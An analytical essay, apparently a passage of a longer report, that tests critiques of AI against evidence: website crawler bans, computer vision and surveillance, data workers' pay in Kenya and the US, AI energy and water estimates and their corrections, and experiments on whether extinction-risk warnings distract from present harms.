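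The same comparison should also count each group's papers, because industrial selection works by raising the output of favoured researchers. If neither the recipients' topics nor their output changed relative to the near misses, the grants would not have steered research in either way. Outsiders cannot run this test without the companies' cooperation, because the companies hold the lists of unsuccessful applicants.

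## Are data and labour taken on unfair terms?

Critics who write about extraction are mainly concerned that AI companies get data about people's lives, and the work of the people who label it, for nothing or very cheaply.

In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) compare data collection with the colonial seizure of land and write that the comparison is not a metaphor. They are referring to colonialism's long-run economic function, which was to dispossess people of resources, make this seem normal, and so fuel the growth of capitalism. Their account does not blame a few rogue companies, as they think the theory of surveillance capitalism does.

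Kate Crawford, who studies the social and political effects of AI, describes it in *Atlas of AI* (2021) as an extractive industry that depends on minerals, energy, cheap labour, and data collected on a vast scale. One of her examples is a US government collection of mug shots used to test face recognition without the consent of the people pictured.

Researchers can measure whether people agreed to hand over their data, what workers earned, whether the work harmed their health, and how companies used the results, but not how much consent or pay is fair. Couldry and Mejias's broadest claim is even harder to test, because they write that it matters little whether someone deletes an app, and they expect little from companies behaving more ethically. They could still object to an economy that treats human life as raw material even if every website had agreed to the copying and every data worker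 earned a good salary.

The comparison with land also has a weak point, because a website's owner still has the text after a company copies it, while a farmer who loses a field can no longer plant it. A critic therefore has to show separately what the owner lost, such as visitors or income.

### Websites that refuse

AI companies collect much of their training text with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. A website's owner can use a file named robots.txt to ask all crawlers, or particular ones, to stay away. The request has no legal force, though the major search engines respect it.

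Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, used these files to track what website owners wanted. They studied the sites behind three public collections of training text, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Their sample included the nearly 4,000 sites that supplied the most text and 10,000 chosen at random. They used an internet archive to retrieve monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt file completely banned at least one crawler belonging to an AI developer or a web archive.

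In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three collections came from restricted sites. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest sites, the share rose in a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and for large news sites it reached nearly 45%. Terms of service restricted more text, including 45% of the text in C4, but most crawlers ignore them.

Bans on crawlers unrelated to AI provide a baseline. Among the largest sites in C4, those that banned Google's search crawler supplied only 1.0% of the text, compared with 25.9% for those that banned OpenAI's crawlers. Most owners who banned OpenAI's crawlers evidently object to AI companies rather than to copying in general. But sites that banned Meta's crawler supplied just 4.1%, probably because many owners had never heard of it rather than because they trust Meta more than OpenAI. A ban on one AI company's crawlers does not cover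 other companies' crawlers unless the owner lists them too.

These figures do not show how many owners would have refused when companies first copied their pages. The text in C4 dates from April 2019, four years before OpenAI announced a crawler that owners could ban by name. Longpre and colleagues take no position on whether owners' earlier silence amounted to consent. AI companies can say they now let owners opt out, and critics can answer that opting out does not remove a page from models already trained on it. The audit also measures the wishes of owners rather than writers. The company that runs a forum may ban crawlers because it hopes to sell its users' posts, and nobody has asked the users what they want.

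More website owners have refused to let AI companies crawl their sites since the 2024 audit. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 10.6% of the million most popular websites banned OpenAI's training crawler in late summer 2025, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that slightly under 60% of the top 500 news sites blocked AI crawlers, compared with under 10% of top retailers. This difference makes sense if retailers want chatbots to mention their products and newspapers have only their text to sell. Both studies count websites rather than amounts of text, so their figures are not directly comparable with the audit's.

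Bans have also become harder to interpret. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which handles over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. This protects site owners who never considered blocking crawlers, but a block no longer shows that the owner chose it.

Search engines have traditionally sent websites visitors in return for copying their pages. According to Cloudflare, in mid-2025 Google's search crawler copied about 14 pages for each visitor it sent, while OpenAI's copied 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Cloudflare has an interest in the subject because it sells tools for blocking crawlers, but modest errors could not explain so large a gap.

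Some owners mainly want a better price. *Web Crawler Restrictions* notes that certain news sites ban every popular AI crawler except one, run by a company that has signed a licensing agreement with them. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that owners cannot use a robots.txt file to set a price or to permit search while forbidding training. Researchers could learn more by offering different fees to a random sample of owners. If most accepted a small fee, their complaint would be about payment, whereas if they refused any reasonable sum, it would be about the use itself.

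### Does computer vision serve surveillance?

Critics also object to what companies and governments do with data once they have it. Their usual example is computer vision, the branch of AI that analyses images and video, because similar software can be used to find a tumour or follow a protester. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues tested how closely computer vision research is connected to surveillance. *Nature* published a later version in 2025.

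The team linked more than 19,000 papers from the 1990 to 2020 editions of CVPR, the field's leading conference, to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Six researchers then read a sample of 100 papers and 100 patents citing them, and recorded the most specific kind of human data each one dealt with.

| | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
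| Places people use, such as homes and roads | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal data, such as preferences | 1% | 5% |
| **Any data about humans** | **90%** | **86%** |
| Unspecified | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

Across the whole collection, the team labelled a patent a surveillance patent if it contained at least one of 57 words they took to indicate surveillance. The number of papers that these patents cite rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

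Most of this rise came from growth in patenting. In the 1990s, patents of any kind cited 664 of the conference's papers, and in the 2010s they cited 2,327. That alone would have multiplied the number by 3.5. Meanwhile the share of these papers with a surveillance patent rose from 50% to 79%, which multiplied it by a further 1.58:

3.5 × 1.58 = 5.5

The change in the share is the better evidence that the field's direction has shifted, because it does not depend on how many patents inventors file.

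Whether these numbers measure surveillance depends on what the word means. Kalluri's team define it broadly, as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people. Both a car that brakes for pedestrians and a police camera that recognises faces meet this definition. The category of places is broader still. The team's example is a paper about dividing a scene into objects, which includes a picture taken inside an office. Counting only bodies and body parts lowers the share of papers from 90% to 71%.

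The word list is a bigger problem. It includes "prisoner" and "surveillance", but also "hand", "man", "office", "street" and "recommend", so a patent might qualify because it contains the phrase "on the other hand". The team checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often refers to computer memory. But ten correct matches out of ten are compatible with a false-match rate as high as 26%, and even small error rates add up over a long list. If each of the 57 words had an independent 2% chance of appearing in a patent for an innocent reason, about two-thirds of harmless patents would contain at least one. Kalluri's team could measure this by applying their list to patents that cite an unrelated field, such as audio compression. If half of those patents also qualified, the 79% would be much less impressive.

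CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower measure and got a far lower figure. It found that less than 10% of computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019 were about tasks such as recognising faces, counting crowds and identifying the same person on different cameras. CSET's figure covers the whole field, whereas the 90% covers only papers cited by a patent.

Kalluri and her co-author Myra Cheng have a good reason to distrust counts of this kind. They told 404 Media, in *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, that researchers often refer to people as "objects". One paper in their sample describes a method for classifying objects and never mentions humans in its text, but the tiny print in a figure lists "person sitting" among the classes. CSET would probably have put such a paper under general-purpose research, so its count may be too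 low, while the count of human data is too high.

Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, used a definition of surveillance closer to what most critics mean, counting information gathering only if it involves actual or potential harm, coercion or control. They documented military or surveillance ties for 44% of 469 companies and institutes that had sponsored the three main computer-vision conferences. However, a sponsor's defence contract does not show that anyone used the conference's research to fulfil it. They also do not say how common such contracts are among technology companies that sponsor no conferences.

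"Data about humans" is therefore a fair measure of how much computer vision deals with people, but it doesn't measure surveillance well. A better measure of surveillance would record whether a system identifies or tracks individuals, whether someone else receives the data, and whether the people concerned can refuse. Kalluri's team made a start by noting who would control the data. They found no guarantee in any of the 200 documents that the data would stay with the person it described, although papers rarely discussed storage.

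### Who answers the surveys

People label many of the examples that models learn from, and AI companies usually hire them through outsourcing firms or online platforms. Nobody has a complete list of these workers, so researchers cannot draw a random sample, and most surveys depend on volunteers.

*Life After Meta* (2026), by the wage-research organisation WageIndicator, reports a survey of 57 data workers in Kenya, conducted with the country's Data Labelers Association. In the previous month, women had earned an average of 21,850 shillings from their main platform or employer, and men 26,107 (roughly $200). Six in ten respondents described their work as mentally exhausting, and nine in ten worried about their future. Some of that worry may have been temporary, because the survey took place just after Meta had ended its contract with the outsourcing company Sama and more than 1,000 people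 had lost their jobs as a result.

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, recruiting through social media and worker networks. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. Some 26% spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and most received no pay for waiting. For someone on median pay, eight unpaid hours of waiting a week would reduce the effective wage to $11.76 an hour, which is above the federal minimum of $7.25 but below the minimum in states such as California.

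Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, surveyed 81 African workers and found short contracts, routine overwork and wages below national averages. Five of the eight authors belong to the steering committee of the African Content Moderators Union, and they and their colleagues based the questions on the experiences of the union's members. They disclose this and consider it a strength because former moderators know what to ask.

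Recruiting survey respondents through unions can still exaggerate how common a problem is. Suppose 300 of 1,000 workers are exhausted. If 20% of the exhausted workers join a union but only 5% of the others do, the union will have 60 exhausted members and 35 others. A survey of every member would find that 63% were exhausted, compared with 30% of the whole workforce.

Recruiting through platforms produces a different bias. If researchers post a survey as a paid task, someone who is online for 40 hours a week is much more likely to see it than someone who logs in for four, so the results will overstate how much workers depend on the platform. They will also miss people who left because the pay was too low or the material too disturbing, which makes conditions look better than they are. Larger samples would reduce random error but correct neither bias. Even if a random sample of 57 workers found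 60% exhausted, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 73%.

Evidence on health is weaker than evidence on pay. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German government, describes anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress among people who repeatedly view violent material. It also says that non-disclosure agreements keep workers from reporting harm. The report relies on consultations and earlier research, which can identify a harm but not show how many workers it affects. The surveys also do not compare data workers with nurses or call-centre staff, who may be just as exhausted. Researchers could assess recruits' mental health before they start work and again six months later, then compare those who moderate violent videos with colleagues who label street scenes for the same employer. If both groups changed equally,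 the violent material would not be the cause.

### One wage, several baselines

Critics and platforms can draw opposite conclusions from the same pay data. Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025), in *Data Work in Egypt*, found that workers earned an average of $59 a month from platforms, about 40% of the country's $147 minimum wage. But they spent only about 12 hours a week on the platforms, and their hourly pay of $1.22 was higher than the national average of $1.01. Which comparison is fairer depends partly on whether workers could get more hours if they wanted them, and many complained that tasks arrived irregularly.

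The best evidence on what data workers would otherwise earn comes from a randomised trial in Nairobi. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) studied 1,115 young people who had applied for a Sama training course. A lottery gave 548 of them the training and a job referral to Sama, 286 only the training, and 281 neither. About half of those referred went on to work at Sama.

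After two and a half years, people with a referral earned 37% more than the comparison group, had an unemployment rate 10 percentage points lower, and were more satisfied with their lives. They worked about 22% more hours, so their hourly pay was only about 12% higher. Training without a referral had no significant effect on earnings by then, which suggests that the gain came from the jobs. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* reports that the comparison group earned an average of 13,440 shillings a month, including the 30% who were unemployed. If the unemployed earned nothing, those with jobs averaged 19,200.

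These figures provide a benchmark for the 21,850 shillings that women in the 2026 survey earned on average. The legal minimums come from WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage* (2026), and the new rates come from The Star's *COTU backs new wage rise as businesses brace for higher labour costs* (2026).

| Baseline | Shillings a month | Women's average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for a general worker, until April 2026 | 16,114 | 36% above |
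| Minimum for a general worker, from May 2026 | 18,047 | 21% above |
| Minimum for a night watchman, from May 2026 | 20,134 | 9% above |
| Trial's comparison group, around 2020 | 13,440 | 63% above |
| Those in the comparison group with jobs | 19,200 | 14% above |
| Living Tariff | varies | below, for every woman surveyed |

The Living Tariff is WageIndicator's estimate of what self-employed people need to cover both their living expenses and the costs of their work, such as internet access, electricity and insurance. Only two in ten men earned that much. The comparison with the trial overstates the data workers' advantage, because prices in Kenya have risen since 2020. They may no longer have an advantage over similar people with jobs.

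No minimum wage in Kenya legally covers this kind of work, and working hours complicate a comparison with the minimum for a general worker. Some men in the survey reported 229 paid hours in a month, which at the men's average pay comes to 114 shillings an hour. Until May, the minimum for a general worker paid by the hour was 144 shillings. The monthly minimum, spread over 45-hour weeks, came to only 83 shillings an hour. A man who worked 229 hours for average pay therefore earned less per hour than the hourly minimum but more than the monthly minimum works out to.

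### The dispute over Sama

Sama's best-known dispute involves the same choice of baseline. *TIME* reported that Kenyans who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Its evidence included payslips, internal documents and interviews with four workers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya*. The legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour, according to BigDATAwire's summary of the story. Three workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages a day, but Sama said the requirement was 70.

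Atkin and colleagues, however, call Sama's pay generous, at about two and a half times the minimum wage. They report an average of $301 a month, including benefits, for 22 nine-hour shifts, which also works out at $1.52 an hour. The trial and *TIME* differ less in the pay they report than in the minimum wage they compare it with, since Kenya sets different minimums for different occupations. They also cover different periods, and *TIME*'s figures are after tax.

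Wendy Gonzalez, Sama's chief executive, presented the trial as evidence of "an ethical supply chain". The trial shows that the jobs left people better off than they would otherwise have been. But participants did tasks such as tagging images, and the trial ended before Sama's work for OpenAI. It therefore cannot show that workers who read about child abuse for similar pay were better off. Pidoux and colleagues also report that Fairwork, a research project that rates employers against published principles, found "a broader culture of fear" at Sama. The company's managers discussed these findings with Fairwork and promised improvements.

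Documents seen by CBS News show that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for each worker, while the workers received about $2. Sama replied that $2 was a fair wage for the region. Naftali Wambalo, a former worker, rejected the idea that "because you are Kenya, $2 is enough for you". He compares the wage with what an American would earn for the same task, while Sama compares it with what other employers pay in Nairobi.

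A worker can also gain from a job and still receive very little of the value it creates. An economist could express this as her share of the gains:

worker's share = (wage − next-best wage) ÷ (client's price − vendor's other costs − next-best wage)

Suppose her next-best job pays $1 an hour. If Sama spent $4 an hour on offices, supervisors and other costs, she received $1 of a total gain of $7.50, or 13%. If those costs were $9, she received $1 of $2.50, or 40%. Sama's accounts would show which cost figure is closer, but people who agreed on her share could still disagree about whether it was fair.

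## How much energy and water does AI use?

Crawford describes AI as an extractive industry that draws on energy, minerals, data and labour, and other critics have added water. These claims are easier to test than most structural critiques because electricity and water use can be measured in standard units and critics published estimates early. Several of the best-known estimates were wrong or widely misread, and some of the corrections came from researchers who are worried about AI's environmental impact.

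### Five cars

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the carbon emissions from training the language models of the time:

pounds of CO₂ = hours × kilowatts × 1.58 × 0.954

The factor 1.58 accounts for an average data centre's overheads, mainly cooling, and 0.954 is the average emissions from American electricity in pounds per kilowatt-hour. Training the big version of the Transformer, a translation model, took 84 hours at about 1.5 kilowatts. Multiplying that energy by both factors gives 192 pounds of emissions.

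The team also estimated the emissions from a neural architecture search, in which Google researchers had a program try many designs for a better Transformer. The search ran for 979 million training steps, compared with 300,000 for a single model. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step took as long as a step of the big Transformer, so they multiplied that model's 84-hour training time by 3,263. They estimated that the search emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), about five times what an average car emits in its lifetime, including fuel.

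*Misinformation by Omission* (2025), by Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues including Strubell, describes how people began to quote "five cars" as the footprint of training any AI model. A tweet with the table of results spread widely, and *MIT Technology Review* and *Forbes* picked it up. The figure is more than 3,000 times too high for training the big Transformer itself. The journalists were not entirely to blame, because the table listed the search under the heading "Training one model".

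The estimate for the search was also wrong. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) used Google's records to correct it. The search tested designs on a small version of the task, and Google trained only the best ones at full size. The estimate was 18.7 times too high for an average organisation and 88 times too high for Google, which had more efficient chips and data centres. The search emitted 3.2 tonnes. Google had an interest in a low figure, but outsiders had to guess only because nobody had published the energy use.

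Developers then trained much bigger models. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reported 32 tonnes of emissions for its own model, about a ninth of the "five cars" estimate it set out to check. But according to Luccioni and colleagues, Google reported 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma models, and Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for a family of Llama models, equivalent to about 200 cars. The "five cars" estimate is therefore probably too low for today's leading models.

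Recent evidence also supports Strubell's original focus on the environmental impact of developing models. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the whole development of Olmo 3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The final training runs emitted 647 tonnes. Experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and hardware manufacturing brought the total to 4,251 tonnes. Post-training the version of the larger model that reasons at length took 17 times as much energy as post-training the ordinary version.

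Industry researchers have made doubtful predictions too. A Google-led team published one in 2022, titled *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. But the power required to train a frontier model has so far roughly doubled every year, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026).

### Three watt-hours

Another famous figure is that a question to ChatGPT takes 3 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for 18 minutes and ten times as much as a Google search takes. Luccioni and colleagues traced the comparison to a 2023 Reuters interview in which John Hennessy, the chairman of Alphabet, said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. In *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, de Vries (2023) combined this remark with the energy per search from a 2009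 Google blog post to get about 3 watt-hours.

Neither number came from measuring ChatGPT. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI and was talking about cost, which need not rise in proportion to electricity use. The figure for searches was 14 years old. De Vries also cited an estimate that ChatGPT ran on 28,936 graphics processors and used 564 megawatt-hours a day. At that rate, ChatGPT would have used as much electricity in less than three days as training GPT-3 did, which was a good reason to pay attention to everyday use.

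Luccioni's team examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy consumption. Of these, 53% repeated the 3 watt-hour figure or the comparison with Google, and only 5% called for caution or more transparency. The team also checked a claim that technology companies like to quote, that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10%. It comes from a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group, which based it on experience with clients and did not publish a detailed calculation.

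Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* gives a newer estimate. A typical answer requires about one second of work by an Nvidia H100 chip. With its share of the server, the chip can draw 1,500 watts, and in practice it draws about 70% of that:

1 second × 1,500 watts × 0.7 = 1,050 watt-seconds, or about 0.3 watt-hours

This is a tenth of the earlier figure. It still depends on assumptions about the model's size and how heavily the chips are used, which only the company could check.

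### What Google measured

In August 2025 Google published measurements from its own data centres in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 watt-hours, the rest of the server for 0.06, and idle machines and data-centre overheads for 0.02 each. Vahdat and Dean (2025) say in their announcement, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, that counting only active chips, as many studies do, would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

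Elsworth and colleagues also report that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. This supports the critics, because it implies that the median prompt in May 2024 used about 8 watt-hours, well above the 3 they were quoting for ChatGPT. Part of the fall may have come from moving most users to a smaller model. Google calculates an average for each model and reports the one for the model that serves the median prompt, so the figure can drop suddenly when that model changes.

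The measurement covers only text, not images or video, and excludes training, users' own devices and the networks that connect them to Google. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts would distort the mean, but those prompts still add to total electricity use. If nine prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and a tenth uses 24, the median is 0.24 and the mean is 2.6. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would then miss more than 90% of the energy.

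Shaolei Ren, a co-author of an earlier estimate of 10 to 50 millilitres per response, told The Verge that Google was hiding critical information by leaving out the water that power stations use, as PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* reports. The amount left out depends on the power supply. Morrison and colleagues used a figure of 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour for a data centre in Texas. At that rate, power generation would add 0.31 millilitres to Google's 0.26, for a total of 0.57 millilitres, or about 11 drops. This would roughly double Google's figure but still be well below the earlier estimate. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, would leave out the water used by power stations because people rarely count it for other industries.

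Other estimates for ordinary questions are close to Google's. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues estimate in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* that a typical query uses 0.31 watt-hours and a long reasoning response uses 3.91, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI inference energy joules per task*. Ostrovsky's estimate for a free chatbot is higher because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

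Agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps, can use far more. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie assumes that a demanding agent task uses 100 watt-hours. She bases this on tests of the chips' energy use, which she doubles to allow for the rest of the data centre.

| Task | Watt-hours | Equivalent in median Gemini prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 | 1 |
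| Typical chatbot query (Oviedo and colleagues) | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| 100-word message to a free chatbot, including development (Ostrovsky) | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Long reasoning response (Oviedo and colleagues) | 3.91 | 16 |
| Demanding agent task (Ritchie) | 100 | 417 |

Asking a chatbot 100 questions in a day uses about as much electricity as the average American uses in just over a minute. Giving an agent 24 demanding tasks uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours, about 7% of an average American's daily electricity. The low figure for a single prompt therefore doesn't show that a programmer who works with agents all day uses little electricity.

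### A thousandfold error in Chile

Karen Hao, who wrote the *MIT Technology Review* article about the five cars, returned to the subject in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). One chapter describes how residents of Cerrillos, a municipality near Santiago, Chile, fought a data centre that Google wanted to build there. Hao wrote that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the municipality's population of about 88,000.

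Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington and calls himself "just some guy" on this subject, noticed that this could not be right. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, divided the municipality's supposed consumption by its population:

5,097,946 litres ÷ 365 days ÷ 88,000 people = 0.16 litres per person per day

That is less than a glass of water, and an adult needs at least two litres just to drink. Masley suspected the figure was in cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each.

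Hao replied to him, shared her source, and confirmed the error after investigating further with a collaborator in Chile. Hao (2025) explains in her published correction that a Chilean government document had labelled the figures "litros de agua" when they were in cubic metres. Google's application allowed for 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year. The residents had used 5.10 billion litres in 2019, so the ratio was 1.045 rather than 1,045. Hao corrected the sentence to say that the data centre could use more water than the whole population of Cerrillos. She took full responsibility for not checking whether the original number was plausible.

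Masley and Hao still disagree about the figure of 169 litres a second, the most that Google could have drawn. Masley points to Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, which had permission to draw the same maximum and used about 20% of it. He therefore estimates that the Chilean site would have added about 3% to the demand on a water system serving 650,000 people. (His post converts 3.8 million litres a day to 1.77 billion a year, but the correct total is 1.39 billion, which makes the share 2.6%.) Hao answers that there is no agreed way to discount the limit for a data centre that has not been built, and that companies can ask for more later. Amazon, for example, asked to raise the limit for three data centres in Aragon, Spain, by 48%. Both positions are reasonable if readers know whether a number is a limit or a forecast.

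Hao also corrected her statement that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study she cited gave this as the amount *withdrawn*, meaning taken from rivers and other sources, including by power stations that return most of it. The amount consumed, meaning lost to evaporation, was about 9% as large. She now refers to water use and specifies that it includes electricity generation.

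Masley praised Hao for being direct and fixing both of the major errors he found. The correction does not show that the residents' worries were unfounded. In a WIRED article republished by Undark, Molly Taft points out that a request for more water than all the residents use is still large, especially in a drought that has lasted nearly 15 years. Google halted the project after a court ordered it to reconsider how climate change might affect the local aquifer.

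### Small prompts and large totals

According to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (trillion watt-hours) of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year. Consumption by data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50%. The agency expects total data centre consumption to reach 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity.

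Chatbot queries account for very little of this electricity use. Ritchie assumes 10 billion queries a day, roughly the number of Google searches, with a high estimate of 1 watt-hour each. They would use 3.65 terawatt-hours a year, compared with the 155 terawatt-hours used by AI-focused data centres. About 98% must therefore go to other uses, but companies do not publish a breakdown. Plausible candidates are training, video generation, advertising, social media feeds and business software.

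A company's claim that a prompt uses less electricity than nine seconds of television and a campaigner's claim that AI's consumption rose by half in a year can both be true, because total consumption is the number of tasks multiplied by the average energy per task. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If a tenfold fall applied to everything AI does, a 50% rise in the total would require 15 times as many tasks. But people are also switching to tasks that need more energy, some of which use hundreds or thousands of times more than simple text.

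Global averages also hide local effects. Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but more than 20% of Ireland's and more than a quarter of Virginia's, according to Ritchie. Per-prompt water figures hide them too. The maximum amount of water that Google requested in Chile would cover 56 billion prompts a day at 0.26 millilitres each, but it would have come from the supply that the people of Cerrillos use. Evaporative cooling uses less electricity but more water, so a design that suits a wet region with coal-fired power may be a poor choice for a dry region with plenty of solar power.

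Evidence on other local harms is mixed. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, rose sharply in Memphis neighbourhoods near an xAI data centre after the company installed gas turbines. Between 2020 and 2025, electricity prices in the American states with the most data centres often rose less than the national average. More recently, according to an independent market monitor, wholesale electricity prices rose 76% in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, and data centres contributed up to a quarter of that rise. Some industry observers blame flawed forecasts of demand instead.

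### Does efficiency backfire?

Critics often reply to news of more efficient models with the rebound argument, or Jevons paradox, that if AI becomes cheaper to run, people will use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use changes when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is below −1, a price cut raises total spending, and it also raises total energy use if energy per unit falls in proportion to the price.

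Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity using the OpenRouter data that also showed how quickly model prices have fallen. Several companies may offer the same open model at different prices, so the team could compare their sales while holding the model's quality constant. The estimate was −1.11. If the price halves, it implies:

use = 2<sup>1.11</sup> = 2.16 times as much

total energy = 2.16 × ½ = 1.08 times as much

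At the estimated elasticity, total energy use would rise by 8%. The standard error is 0.22, so the true elasticity could plausibly lie between −0.68 and −1.54, which corresponds to anything from a 20% fall in energy use to a 45% rise.

A more basic problem with the 8% figure is that when one supplier cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other suppliers of the same model, which adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's software also automatically sends some requests to cheaper suppliers. The whole market's response must therefore be weaker than −1.11, and is probably weaker than −1. Demirer's team interpret their result as evidence against a rebound in the short run.

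These results don't settle the long-run effect, since a firm may need months to redesign its work around cheaper AI. The average price paid per token, the small unit of text that models process, stayed fairly steady in 2025 even though the price of each level of ability fell a lot. Customers seem to have spent some of the savings on better models, which often use more energy.

AI use would probably have grown even without efficiency gains, so growth in total consumption does not show whether the rebound argument is right. A cloud company could get better evidence by giving a random sample of its customers a 50% discount for a year and recording how much AI they used from all suppliers. If they used less than twice as much as other customers, the rebound argument would fail for them, at least over a year. If they used more than twice as much, efficiency alone might not reduce the industry's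 demand for electricity.

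## Does talk of extinction risk distract from present harms or help companies?

Some critics who study biased hiring software, data labour and data centres also criticise AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The dispute became prominent in May 2023, when leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". *Nature* objected in an editorial, quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Meredith Whittaker called the warnings a "ghost story" that hijacked attention from the problems regulation needs to solve.

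The critique is most persuasive when it does not accuse anyone of lying. Legislators, journalists and foundations have limited time and money, and human extinction sounds more important than a rejected job application. A warning that a product could end civilisation also makes the product sound extremely powerful. Developers are best placed to test for such dangers, so lawmakers ask them for advice and may accept company tests in place of binding rules. Deepak P. (2024) adds in *AI Safety* that the "safety" label can give exploitative and harmful systems "a veneer of safety". On this account, people whom AI harms today lose attention and companies gain influence.

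The argument combines three hypotheses. Warnings of extinction may make the public care less about present harms. These warnings may also divert money and political attention from those harms, whatever the public thinks. Companies may use the language of safety to shape or avoid regulation, which they could do without distracting anyone.

### What people thought after reading the headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public opinion in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to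 rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. If extinction talk distracts people, those who read about extinction should have rated present harms lower than the control group. The table shows the differences.

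| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

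Six of the seven differences are increases, but only the first is statistically significant after adjusting for the large number of hypotheses. The other is a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, which narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold. The third experiment repeated that question with more people and found no fall. By a rough calculation, its result is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

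Participants did take in the headlines. Those who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points out of five in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They still considered present harms more likely.

The experiments cannot show the effect of years of news coverage, because participants saw only five headlines and answered straight away. By 2024 even the control group had already heard a year of warnings, so the experiments measured the effect of slightly more exposure. Rating scales also let people score every problem highly without choosing between them. Someone may rate both bias and extinction at eight out of ten but write to her representative about only one of them.

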